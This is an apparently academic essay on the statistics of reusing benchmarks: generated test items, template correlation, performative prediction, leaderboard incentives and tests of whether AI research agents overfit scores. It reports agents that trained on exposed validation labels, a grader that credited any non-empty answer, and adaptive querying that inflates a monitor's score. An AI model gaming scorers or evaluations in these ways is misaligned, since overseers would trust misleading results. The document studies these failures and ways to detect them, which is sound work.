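Suppose the organiser uses the old method of scoring each of k queries on a new block, here m independent items generated only after the analyst submits the model. Every score then has the same margin around the model's accuracy on generated items as if the analyst had fixed all k models in advance, and that margin depends on k only through its logarithm. With 10,000 new items per query and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.5 points for 5,000 queries and 3.0 points for a million. The majority vote of random classifiers would score about 50% on these items.

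New blocks were impractical because they used up so many items. A generator removes the shortage, leaving only the work of running each model on m new items. The organiser can also remove the winner's curse by scoring the winner once more on a new set.

### The gap between the generator and the target

The guarantee concerns accuracy on generated items. Let G be their distribution, and let P be the distribution of the items that matter, such as real transcripts. For any loss between 0 and 1,

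$$\big|\mathbb{E}_G[\text{loss}]-\mathbb{E}_P[\text{loss}]\big| \le \max_A |G(A)-P(A)|$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that G and P give to the same set of items, and the difference in loss can be this large. If 30% of real transcripts are of kinds that the generator never produces, a monitor can be right on every generated transcript and wrong on 30% of real ones. Raising m from 10,000 to ten million narrows the margin around the generated score to less than a tenth of a point but doesn't reduce the 30-point gap between generated and real transcripts.

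Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same argument to safety tests. If a model produces no harmful answers on one distribution of prompts, that puts no limit on its rate of harm in deployment unless something links the two distributions. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. (The real queries were mostly ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks.)

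The bound describes the worst possible model, and most models don't fail on exactly the items that a generator leaves out. But an analyst who selects only on the generated score will keep any change that raises it, even one that lowers accuracy on P. Mistakes in the generator make this easy. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) audited two public collections and confirmed material defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine generators from SynLogic. One Reasoning Gym scorer gave full credit to any non-empty answer, so an agent could score 100% on that task without solving any problems, however many new ones the generator produced.

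### A million items from 50 templates

The organiser often wants to know how a model does on kinds of problem that no template covers yet. The T templates in the generator are then a sample from all the templates that somebody might have written. Items from the same template are not independent evidence about how the model would do on new templates, because a model that solves one item will probably solve the others.

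Survey statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is the share of the variation in item scores that lies between templates. If ρ is 1, the model gets either all or none of a template's items right. With c items from each template, the whole test is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Tc}{1+(c-1)\rho}$$

independent items. As c grows, this approaches T/ρ and then stops growing.

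| Items from 50 templates | Effective items, ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 91 | 263 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 99 | 459 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 100 | 500 |

Without an assumption about ρ, a guarantee has to be based on the first of these columns. For one model chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality with 50 templates gives a margin of 19 points for accuracy on new templates, even if the million items measure accuracy on those 50 almost exactly.

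The correlation can be large in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,030 independent questions. Such corrections can go wrong on small tests. In simulations with clustered questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

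For GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh's team generated 50 versions of each of 100 templates, which gave 50 test sets of 100 questions. Scores on the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. The team took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but if a model is right 80% of the time, chance alone would make the best and worst of 50 independent 100-item sets differ by about 18 points. The observed ranges were narrower, probably because every set reused the same templates. They imply a correlation between items from the same template (ρ) of very roughly 0.3 to 0.55, which would make the 5,000 items equivalent to only 200 to 300 independent ones.

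A better sign of a problem was that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on typical generated versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the originals had leaked into training data, and fresh items can expose that kind of memorisation. Some newer models are much less sensitive to changes in a question. *Beyond Compression* (2026) gave models three rewordings of each problem and measured how often a model that solved at least one failed another. For Qwen3-4B, this rate fell from 51% before post-training to 6% after it. For an older mathematics model, DSMath-7B, it was still 56% at the end of training.

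Adaptive reuse still occurs with templates, because newly generated items come from the same ones. Suppose a generator has 50 equally likely transcript templates, half of which always produce safe transcripts and half always unsafe ones, and the analyst can tell which template produced each transcript.

1. The analyst submits a monitor that gives each template an arbitrary label.
2. In each later query, the analyst changes the label for one template. Accuracy on generated transcripts rises or falls by two points.
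3. With 10,000 new transcripts per query, a score has a standard deviation of half a point, so the direction is nearly always clear.
4. After 51 queries, the analyst combines the labels that raised the score.

The final monitor correctly classifies almost every fresh transcript from this generator but does no better than chance on new templates. Every score along the way accurately estimated performance on G, so the overfitting gap for generated items is close to zero. To bound the error on new templates, the organiser has to apply the limits on test-set reuse with T in place of n.

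### What models learn from more items and more templates

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built Procgen, a set of 16 programs that each generate endless levels of a simple video game. To see how far skills carry over, they trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on new levels. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 training levels.

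That experiment varied the number of items from one generator, whereas Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) varied the number of generators in *RLVE*. They wrote 400 generators, covering problems such as sorting, Sudoku and integration, and kept 50 out of training. They trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others, and each increase improved all four models' accuracy on the 50 unseen generators. Even one generator can supply unlimited problems, so a larger supply can't explain the improvement.

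The number of tasks a generator can produce is a poor guide to their variety. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiscoGen, which can generate about 99 billion research tasks for AI agents. They all come from 14 domains, and one domain accounts for 98% of them. Goldie and colleagues tuned an agent's prompt on between 1 and 30 tasks and rated the results by comparing agents in pairs. On new tasks from the domains used for tuning, the rating rose from 965 with one task to 1,067 with 30. On domains left out of the tuning, it rose from 983 to 1,024, but the 95% intervals for those two ratings overlap.

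Other experiments left out templates within a single benchmark. MedAgentBench, a test of medical agents, has ten templates, and *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) built practice tasks from four of them. Scores on the other six rose by 14 to 44 points. Of the four practised templates, two that were among the easiest gained 58 and 81 points, and the other two, which were the hardest, gained less than 7. The agents had clearly learned something general, but the experiment can't separate the effect of practising a template from the effect of its difficulty.

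Transfer is easier when the templates left out of training resemble those included. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on a random half of the solution patterns, and the models averaged almost 70% on four-number problems. The smaller model averaged 25% on five-number problems. A random half is a fair sample of all the patterns, so these results fit the two-level calculation, which gives no guarantee for longer problems.

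Results on ordinary benchmarks are mixed. Zeng and colleagues trained a model on all 400 generators, and its average score across six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.4 points. When Sileo and colleagues added Reasoning Gym items to a three-billion-parameter model's training data, its score on DROP rose from 33.1 to 39.2, but its score on a set of algorithmic reasoning tasks fell from 43.6 to 40.7.

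### What access to a generator permits

Anyone who can run a generator can make training data with it, check a solution on thousands of examples, or search it for failures.

Moffitt (2025), in *ARC-GEN*, used generators to prevent memorisation. In each puzzle of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Google held a contest for the shortest programs that implement the rules of 400 of these puzzles. With only a few examples per puzzle, contestants could have stored the answers in their programs. Moffitt wrote a generator for every puzzle and required submissions to be right on 100,000 examples in total. Storing that many answers would make a program far too long to win.

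A program can pass a test built from generated items and still depend on the generator's range. Moffitt ran programs written for an earlier project, BARC, on examples from two generators. The programs were always right on examples from ARC-GEN, which stay close to the original puzzles. Their success rate was 3.7% on examples from RE-ARC, which varies features such as colours, grid sizes and the number of objects more widely. ARC-GEN's narrow range suits a contest about the original puzzles, but it is too narrow to support a claim that a program has captured the general rule.

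Searching a generator's outputs can reveal failures that random sampling misses. If a kind of failure has probability 1/m under G, a random sample of m items contains no example of it 37% of the time. Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, studied programs that generate an image with a known correct answer from 13 to 69 numbers controlling things like lighting, layout and pose. They trained vision models on random scenes, then used two million queries per model to search for the scene on which it did worst. They also tried each model on the worst scenes found for other models.

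| Task and error measure | Worst of 65,536 random scenes | Worst found by search | Worst found by search after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface direction, degrees | 5.5 | 43.4 | 16.0 |
| Position of body joints, millimetres | 114 | 569 | 320 |

The first two columns of errors are for models trained on random scenes. For the last column, a search algorithm looked for difficult scenes throughout training and added them to each batch. Across four tasks, this cut the worst error by a factor of 3.15 on average, but the median error in surface direction rose from 0.9 to 1.7 degrees.

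Nugent and Deng trained and tested these models with the same generator, so they showed an improvement only on scenes it can produce. Even among those scenes, the search can miss bad cases. On the task with 69 parameters, testing the adversarially trained models on scenes that had defeated other models revealed a worst error 2.65 times as large as their own searches had found.

The same kind of search works on text. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) took 300 templates from GSM-Symbolic and two similar collections and searched for names and numbers that would make a problem hard for a particular model. Accuracy fell up to five times as much as it did on random versions. A model can therefore have a high average on fresh items and still fail on items that someone with the generator can find deliberately.

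### Reusing the random seed

A generator's random choices come from a seed, and the same seed always produces the same items. If the organiser keeps the seed fixed, the test set is static and all the usual limits on adaptive queries apply. If the code and seed are both public, an agent can generate the entire test and its answers in advance.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on the same sequence of levels in every episode. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the sequence became random, they turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general. Fixed samples are still common. According to *Frontier Learning* (2026), earlier work on training reasoning models has mostly used generators to make a dataset in advance and kept it unchanged for the whole run. Zeng's team also tested on a fixed set of 2,500 problems.

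Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of the noise, which is a good reason to reuse items. If their item scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be on separate questions. The organiser can keep this advantage by choosing a new seed for every submission and running both the new model and the current best on the resulting items, though this requires a second evaluation each time.

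A private seed keeps the test items secret, but contestants can still overfit to the templates. The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) keeps its seed secret but publishes its generator, so anyone can inspect how it makes its held-out cases, and contestants know every family of problem in advance. It releases only overall results, because an agent's solution to a case would disclose the answer.

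### Held-out generators and secret templates

The natural response is to hide some templates or generators as well. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 contest based on Procgen for which the organisers wrote four additional games that contestants never saw. Contestants submitted training code instead of finished agents. For the generalisation ranking, the organisers ran the code on 200 levels of each of 20 games, including the secret ones, and tested the resulting agents on 1,000 random levels. The winner scored 0.61 on a scale that runs to about 1, compared with 0.20 for the organisers' baseline.

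Code that worked only on the public games would have done badly on the secret ones. But four games are far too few to guarantee performance on new games, since Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 68 percentage points. The organisers also reused these games. One secret game counted for half the score in the first full round and appeared again in all later rounds. The whole contest received 4,805 submissions.

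More generators help, but the organiser has to limit how often they are reused, as with any other test set. With 400 secret generators, used once on a single finished model, the margin for new generators of the same kind is 6.8 points. If an agent makes 1,000 submissions and learns only whether each one beats the best so far, with at most seven improvements, the margin at the seventh improvement is 22 points. To recover the fresh-item guarantee, the organiser would need new templates for every query. Even with a five-point tolerance, each of 5,000 queries would need about 2,400 new templates.

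Secrecy also has limits. A company that tests its model through its own servers can read the questions, and a few versions of one problem may be enough to reconstruct the template. Hidden tests can also measure the wrong thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated a market with 13 benchmarks and replaced public tests with private ones that weighted skills somewhat differently. The change did not always bring scores closer to what users needed, and on three benchmarks it widened the gap.

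People wrote most of the templates discussed here by hand, which is why there are so few. Language models could write many more, although Zeng's team found in early attempts that people still had to check for ambiguous questions, unreliable generators and weak scoring. Another option is to generate the rules along with the details, as Reasoning Core does for some of its planning problems and games. Both methods can make T very large. The program or model that writes the templates is then the generator, and measuring the distance between its output and the target still requires real items. A set of 1,000 real transcripts can measure this distance for one finished monitor with a margin of 4.3 points, provided that nobody has used the transcripts to choose the monitor.

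## What happens when the test distribution reacts to the models it scores?

A generator draws items from the same distribution whatever model it tests, but adversarial annotators shift the distribution because each new model changes what they write next. Performative prediction is the general theory of this kind of feedback. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced it in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which mainly concerns predictions about people. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

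Economists had worried about this for decades. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, describe a result that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved in 1954. If an outcome between 0 and 1 depends continuously on the published forecast, at least one forecast will still be correct after it is published. On a graph of outcome against forecast, a continuous curve from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. A curve with a jump can miss the diagonal, and jumps are also the main difficulty for benchmarks.

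### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ be a model's parameters and ℓ(z; θ) its loss on an item z. Deploying the model produces new data from a distribution D(θ), and the same model always produces the same distribution. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data it has produced:

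$$\theta_{\text{stable}} \in \arg\min_{\theta'}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta')$$

Builders can check whether a model is stable by collecting data while it is deployed, training the best model they can on that data, and seeing whether the new model does better on it. Optimality is harder to check because nobody sees the data another model would produce until someone deploys that model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where the data give no reason to change the model even though a better one may exist.

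### When retraining converges

In repeated retraining, builders deploy a model, collect the data it produces, deploy the best model for those data, and start again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges under conditions on three constants:

- **Sensitivity, s.** Changing the parameters by a distance r moves the data distribution by at most sr. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.
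- **Strong convexity, γ.** As a function of θ, the loss curves upwards at least as steeply as γθ²/2.
- **Smoothness, β.** Moving an item by a distance r changes the gradient of the loss by at most βr. (Here β is not a chance of failure.)

If s is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable point from any starting model. Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most sβ/γ, so if this ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of at least 1,000.

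The proof compares two deployed models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) be the best model for the data that θ produces.

1. G(φ) is the best model for D(φ), so the average gradient there is zero (leaving aside models at the edge of the permitted range).
2. Replacing D(φ) with D(θ) moves the data by at most s‖θ − φ‖. By smoothness, the average gradient at G(φ) is now at most βs‖θ − φ‖.
3. Under strong convexity, a point with a gradient of size g is at most g/γ from the minimum. The minimum for D(θ) is G(θ), so

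$$\|G(\theta)-G(\phi)\| \le \frac{s\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\phi\|$$

4. If sβ/γ is below 1, every round of retraining brings any two models closer together by at least this factor. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one fixed point, and retraining converges to it.

### A worked example

Suppose an investor announces a position θ in an asset, where a negative θ is a bet against it. The return per unit is z and the cost of holding the position is θ²/2, so the loss is

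$$\ell(z;\theta) = -z\theta + \theta^2/2$$

Other traders react to the announcement, which makes the average return 1 + sθ. They copy the investor if s is positive and trade against the position if it is negative. Both γ and β equal 1, so the theorem requires |s| < 1.

An investor who takes the latest average return as given chooses a position equal to it. Retraining therefore replaces θ with 1 + sθ, and the stable point is 1/(1 − s). An investor who allows for the other traders' reaction minimises −(1 + sθ)θ + θ²/2, and the optimum is 1/(1 − 2s) if s is below one half.

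| Round | Position with s = 0.25 | Position with s = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 1.31 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.33 | −0.49 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.59 |

With s = 0.25, retraining settles at a position of 1.33 and earns an average profit of 0.89. The optimum is 2, with a profit of 1. Retraining doesn't reach it because a larger position would earn less if the return stayed at its current level. With s = −1.2, there is still a stable point at 0.45, but retraining overshoots it by more each round.

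Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result either. With s = 0.6, retraining converges to a position of 2.5, with a profit of 3.1, but profit keeps rising with the size of the position. If positions are capped at 10, the optimum is 10, with a profit of 20. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable points and optima are at most 2Ls/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, so the two are close when the data react weakly.

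### A benchmark as a distribution map

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest that performativity can inform the study of dynamic benchmarks, but they give no convergence theorem for such benchmarks. The following correspondence is an analogy.

| Performative prediction | Dynamic benchmark |
|---|---|
| Deployed model θ | Current best model |
| Distribution map D(θ) | Rule for refreshing the test |
| Retraining | Builders' response to the new items |
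| Stable point | Model whose own refreshed test gives builders no reason to change it |
| Optimum | Model with the lowest error on the test that it brings about |

A stable point or an optimum can have low population accuracy. Suppose monitor A is wrong on 5% of real transcripts and 20% of the test that annotators write in response to it, while monitor B is wrong on 8% of real transcripts and 10% of its own test. Monitor B has the lower performative risk, perhaps only because its annotators ran out of ideas. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering risk by changing the test distribution "steering", as opposed to "learning". Shirali and colleagues avoid the problem by judging success on a fixed target distribution.

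### Error-seeking tests can jump

The convergence theorem assumes that a small change in the model has a small effect on the data. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that violates this assumption. The model is a number between 0 and 1 that predicts an outcome under squared loss. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever and there is no stable point.

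A test made from the current model's errors can jump in the same way. Suppose two monitors are each wrong on one transcript in 10,000, but never the same one. They agree on 99.98% of transcripts, yet tests made from their errors share no items. If both error rates halve, half as much disagreement replaces the whole test. The test's sensitivity, measured relative to disagreement between models, therefore grows without limit as models improve, and the best models are the furthest from meeting the theorem's condition.

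Adding ordinary transcripts to the test doesn't necessarily help. Suppose monitor A is wrong on 2% of ordinary transcripts and monitor B on 5%, and B is right on a tenth of the transcripts A gets wrong. The organiser replaces the test each round with a new one, in which half the transcripts are ordinary and half are ones the current monitor gets wrong.

| Test made in response to | Error rate of A | Error rate of B |
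|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 47.5% |
| B | 19% | 52.5% |

If A is the current monitor, B does better on the new test. Once builders switch to B, A does better on the next one. Builders who always choose the winner on the latest test will alternate between A and B forever, although A is clearly the better monitor on ordinary transcripts.

### Accuracy and finite samples

Accuracy also fails the convexity condition. As a model's parameters change, its answer to an item stays the same until it flips, so the loss is a series of steps. Even a smooth, convex loss is not enough to ensure that retraining converges without strong convexity. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the loss is proportional to yθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and deployment sets y to sθ. Retraining moves any positive θ to −1 and any negative θ to 1, so it alternates between the two however small s is.

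Builders usually train on a smoother loss than accuracy, but a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the data distribution depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits benchmarks better because annotators react to a model's answers, not its weights. It also helps with convexity, because squared error is strongly convex in the predictions even when it isn't in the weights. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) redefines sensitivity to measure a shift by how much it alters prediction errors. Neither change makes an error-seeking test continuous, as the two monitors that agree on 99.98% of transcripts show.

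The basic theorem also assumes that builders see the whole distribution. In Perdomo and colleagues' version for finite samples, the number of new items needed per round grows exponentially with the number of features that describe an item. With 20 features, halving the permitted distance from the stable point multiplies the requirement by about a million. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a less demanding method that takes a small gradient step after each item. The model's expected squared distance from the stable point is roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps, but the method needs the same limit on s.

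### Keeping old data and mixing models

In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) showed that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest converges for a broader class of problems. In the investor example with s = −1.2, an investor who weights the returns from all rounds so far equally chooses 0, 1, 0.40, 0.44, 0.448 and so on, approaching the stable point of 0.45 instead of diverging from it.

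Many dynamic benchmarks keep their old items, which has a similar damping effect. If the organiser in the monitor example kept all earlier tests with equal weight, builders would choose A in about nine rounds out of ten. They would still switch to B occasionally, because no stable choice exists. Even when a process does settle, its error may remain high, since the path design can stall after three rounds.

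Another approach is to look for a stable mixture of models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a stability result that holds for any distribution map, including one that jumps. A mixture is stable if no single model has a lower average loss than the mixture on the data the mixture produces. In the example where the outcome jumps at one half, an equal mixture of the predictions 0.49 and 0.50 has an average loss of 0.255. The best single prediction for the resulting data has a loss of 0.250, so the mixture is almost stable.

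This works because the two predictions are close together but produce opposite outcomes. Such a compromise isn't always possible with accuracy. If A and B are the only monitors available, every mixture of them has an average error at least three points higher than one of the two would have on the same tests. The result therefore holds for any distribution map only with some losses.

Finding a stable mixture can also take many deployments, each of which would correspond to a refresh of the benchmark. For a model with d parameters and a stability margin τ, the algorithm in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) needs about d log(1/τ) deployments and d/τ² samples, ignoring constants and further logarithms. With a margin of 0.01, that is about 460 deployments and a million samples for 100 parameters, and billions of deployments for a billion parameters.

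In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) derived bounds on how well models generalise when the sample, the population or both react to predictions. In the worst case, the sample moves to confirm the predictions while the population moves to contradict them. By analogy, a public test could become easier for a popular model while real use becomes harder, widening the gap between test score and population accuracy even without repeated queries. The bounds concern general prediction problems, and the paper illustrates them with data on job training.

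### Developers who react to one another

A benchmark usually has many developers, and each one's best choice depends on what the others do. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Adhyyan Narang and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under suitable conditions on the loss, simultaneous retraining by several decision-makers can converge when the data react to all of them. Leaderboards add competition for rank, which recent work models as a game. In most of these games, the developers react to the test and to one another, but the test doesn't react to the models.

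*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies a game in which an organiser announces how a benchmark will score models. Developers then decide how much extra training to do for that benchmark. Each pays for its extra training and receives a reward for its rank. At a Nash equilibrium, no developer can gain by changing only its own decision.

Under their assumptions, any equilibrium in which each developer chooses a definite amount of training ranks models by their underlying quality. The developer in last place is then paying for training that doesn't improve its rank, so it should stop. The developer above it can then stop too without losing its place, and so on up the ranking. The only possible equilibrium is therefore that nobody trains for the benchmark. But if overtaking the next model costs less than the extra reward, some developer will start training, so no equilibrium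 of this kind exists.

Chen and colleagues propose that the organiser train every submission on the same benchmark data before scoring it. Extra training brings diminishing returns, so a model would then need more of it to overtake a rival. They estimated the effect for five sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. Without the organiser's training, 18 extra steps were enough to change a rank, whereas after 3,000 steps of common training it would take 384,668. The larger number is extrapolated from curves fitted to runs of up to 3,000 steps, so its exact value means little. The theorem also leaves out noise in the scores, and a model's score after common training partly reflects how well it adapts.

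Rewarding rank causes the same problem as error-seeking tests, because a tiny change can have a large effect. A smoother reward can allow an equilibrium, though not always a good one. *Gaperon* (2025) models deliberate contamination as a game in which developers choose how much benchmark data to include in training and gain an advantage proportional to how far they exceed the average. Depending on the costs of contamination, the unique equilibrium is either no contamination or the same positive level for everyone, in which case all developers bear the costs without gaining an advantage.

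Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that when developers care about their win rate against rivals, an equilibrium exists if returns to investment diminish fast enough compared with the curvature of the win probability. They also give a two-developer example with no equilibrium, in which a small lead wins almost every comparison. Equal investments can't last because each developer gains by spending slightly more, and if only one invests, the other gains by overtaking it.

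They then examined ratings of 422 models on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%. Developers also improved more in categories where they were further behind, gaining about 4.8 more points for every additional 10 points of gap. These data can't show that the leaderboard caused the convergence. But if models on any leaderboard become more closely matched, overtaking takes less effort, which makes an equilibrium less likely in Chen and colleagues' game.

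Other work, which keeps the rivals fixed, includes *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026), which calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks, the median was 13 when the leaderboard averaged scores and 22 when it averaged win rates. These numbers measure resistance to a single developer and could change if rivals responded. Developers can also choose which models to enter. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) examines a correction in which developers rank their own models, though they may have reasons to rank them dishonestly.

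### A test that changes from round to round

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, comes closest to a theorem about refreshed benchmarks with a strategic developer. The evaluator in the paper wants a model that does well on all socially relevant tasks, but the evaluator knows only some of those tasks. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list that leaves some tasks out, there are always cases where the developer's best choice is bad for society. If the evaluator draws a task at random from a private list, the developer has to prepare for every task that might be on the list. The loss to society is then at most 4B times the total variation distance between the developer's guess at the mix of tasks and the true mix, where B is the largest difference between two models' scores on any task.

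Repeated tests gradually reveal the private list. With k tasks per round and N possible tasks in all, Truong and colleagues bound the loss after t rounds by

$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+N}$$

The loss cannot exceed B, so this bound is uninformative once kt reaches a third of N. With 400 possible tasks and four per round, that happens after 34 rounds.

The evaluator can counter this by correcting the mix of tasks as well as drawing new ones. In each round, they find an under-represented kind of task, for example from users' complaints, and move a fixed share of the test's weight towards it. If that share is 10%, the part of the bound due to the initial mismatch halves about every seven rounds. Another part, due to randomness in finding the gaps, remains unless the corrections are very broad or very small. In simulations based on the question set MMLU-Pro, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds without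 correction, but peaked and then declined with corrections of 10% or 20%.

This refresh rule moves the test towards a fixed target, the tasks that matter to society, instead of towards the latest model's errors. It therefore avoids the jumps of the error-seeking rule, but it depends on how quickly the evaluator can find and add missing tasks. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large public suite of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

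## Do AI research agents overfit the scores they optimize?

AI research agents lack some of the habits that may keep human researchers from overfitting to test sets. But in experiments so far, agents that could see only their scores have shown little overfitting to large test sets. The results are less reassuring for small, narrow or noisy benchmarks.

### Rebuilding a model from a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues ran agents built on Claude Opus on eight machine-learning tasks, such as predicting income from census data, classifying images and training a small language model. On each task, an agent called the explorer trained one model after another and saw each one's score on a validation set, which served as the reused test set. A second set of the same size, which no agent could query, measured performance on fresh items. The explorers ran for up to several hundred rounds, and scores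 on the two sets stayed close on all eight tasks.

One possible reason is that good models have short descriptions, as Arora and Zhang proposed for human research. This is easy to test with agents, because a new agent has no information about an earlier run except what is in its prompt.

1. Whenever the explorer found a new best model, a second agent read the records of the run and compressed the method into a prompt of at most 64 tokens, and again into at most 32. (A token is a word or part of one.)
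2. A third agent, the reproducer, received this prompt and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code. Its instructions ruled out any tuning.
3. The rebuilt model passed if the explorer's validation score was no more than 5% better, in relative terms.

The explorers produced 41 such models, and 38 passed with 32-token prompts. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Doubling the prompt length to 64 tokens left the count at 38.

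One language model had about 30 settings that differed from the defaults. For each prompt length, five reproducers tried to recreate the model, and their versions performed as well as the original with prompts as short as 16 tokens. Performance dropped sharply at eight tokens, when the prompt had no room for details such as the batch size.

The 5% criterion is loose, though. Reproducers with an empty prompt averaged 91.1% on a sentiment task, where the best model from the one-bit runs scored 94.3%, and 79.2% on the income task, where the best model scored 81.9%. Even an empty prompt would therefore have come within 5% on both. The test is more informative on a gene-expression task, where an empty prompt gave 62% and the search reached about 75%. All four models from that task passed. Memorisation is a possible objection to the results on public datasets, but the gene-expression data were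 synthetic, so Claude is unlikely to have memorised them in training.

A 32-token prompt doesn't guarantee much by itself either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can carry about 550 bits, for which the description-length bound gives a margin of 20 points with 5,000 items and 6 points with 50,000. The bound applies only to the rebuilt model, not to the explorer's own. Bertran and colleagues point out that the bound treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although real prompts come from a much smaller set of familiar choices. The observed agreement is therefore better evidence than the bound.

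### Searching with one bit per submission

The second experiment replaced the scores with the one-bit Ladder, which reveals only whether a model beat the best so far. Each explorer could make 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. Over three runs per task, explorers with this feedback did as well as or slightly better than those with full scores on all eight tasks.

This suggests that the agents made little use of the exact numbers. They mostly chose between quite different methods, such as two network designs. One bit is enough to show which method is better when the difference is large, but it may not be enough for a search that depends on many tiny gains.

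The one-bit runs also come with guarantees. For the five classification tasks, the final models had these validation scores and margins:

| Task | Validation items | Final accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.2 points |
| Gene expression | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.1 points |
| Sentiment | 20,000 | 94.3% | 1.0 points |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 2.5 points |

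The measured gaps between validation scores and scores on the untouched set ranged from 0 to 1.9 points, all within the margins. If the 1.9-point gap came from a final model, chance alone is unlikely to explain it, because at these accuracies the difference between two scores of a fixed model has a standard deviation of at most half a point. An earlier, less accurate model could more easily show a gap that large by chance.

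### When agents can read the validation items

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They put the validation items and labels in the explorer's workspace and told it that its sole objective was to maximise validation performance. For some tasks they also added wrong labels or shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 items for CIFAR-10.

The agents trained on the validation items. Of the 102 models that set a new record, 38 had a validation score more than 10% better than their score on the untouched set. The researchers then had reproducers rebuild each model using a 128-token prompt, and flagged every model whose validation score was more than 5% better than its rebuilt version's. This flagged all 38 overfitted models and 6 of the other 64.

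That detection rate is good, but the case is easy, because a reproducer without the validation items is bound to lose any advantage the agent gained by training on them. The experiment doesn't show that the method would detect an agent that overfits by combining thousands of scores. The method would also miss small amounts of overfitting, since a model that gains three points by luck can pass the 5% criterion. Still, a developer can use it to check for gross overfitting by rebuilding a model from a short prompt, without using any new test items.

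### Safety benchmarks with 200 items

Safety benchmarks are often far smaller than these validation sets. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments on ten kinds of misbehaviour, using benchmarks that averaged about 200 test items.

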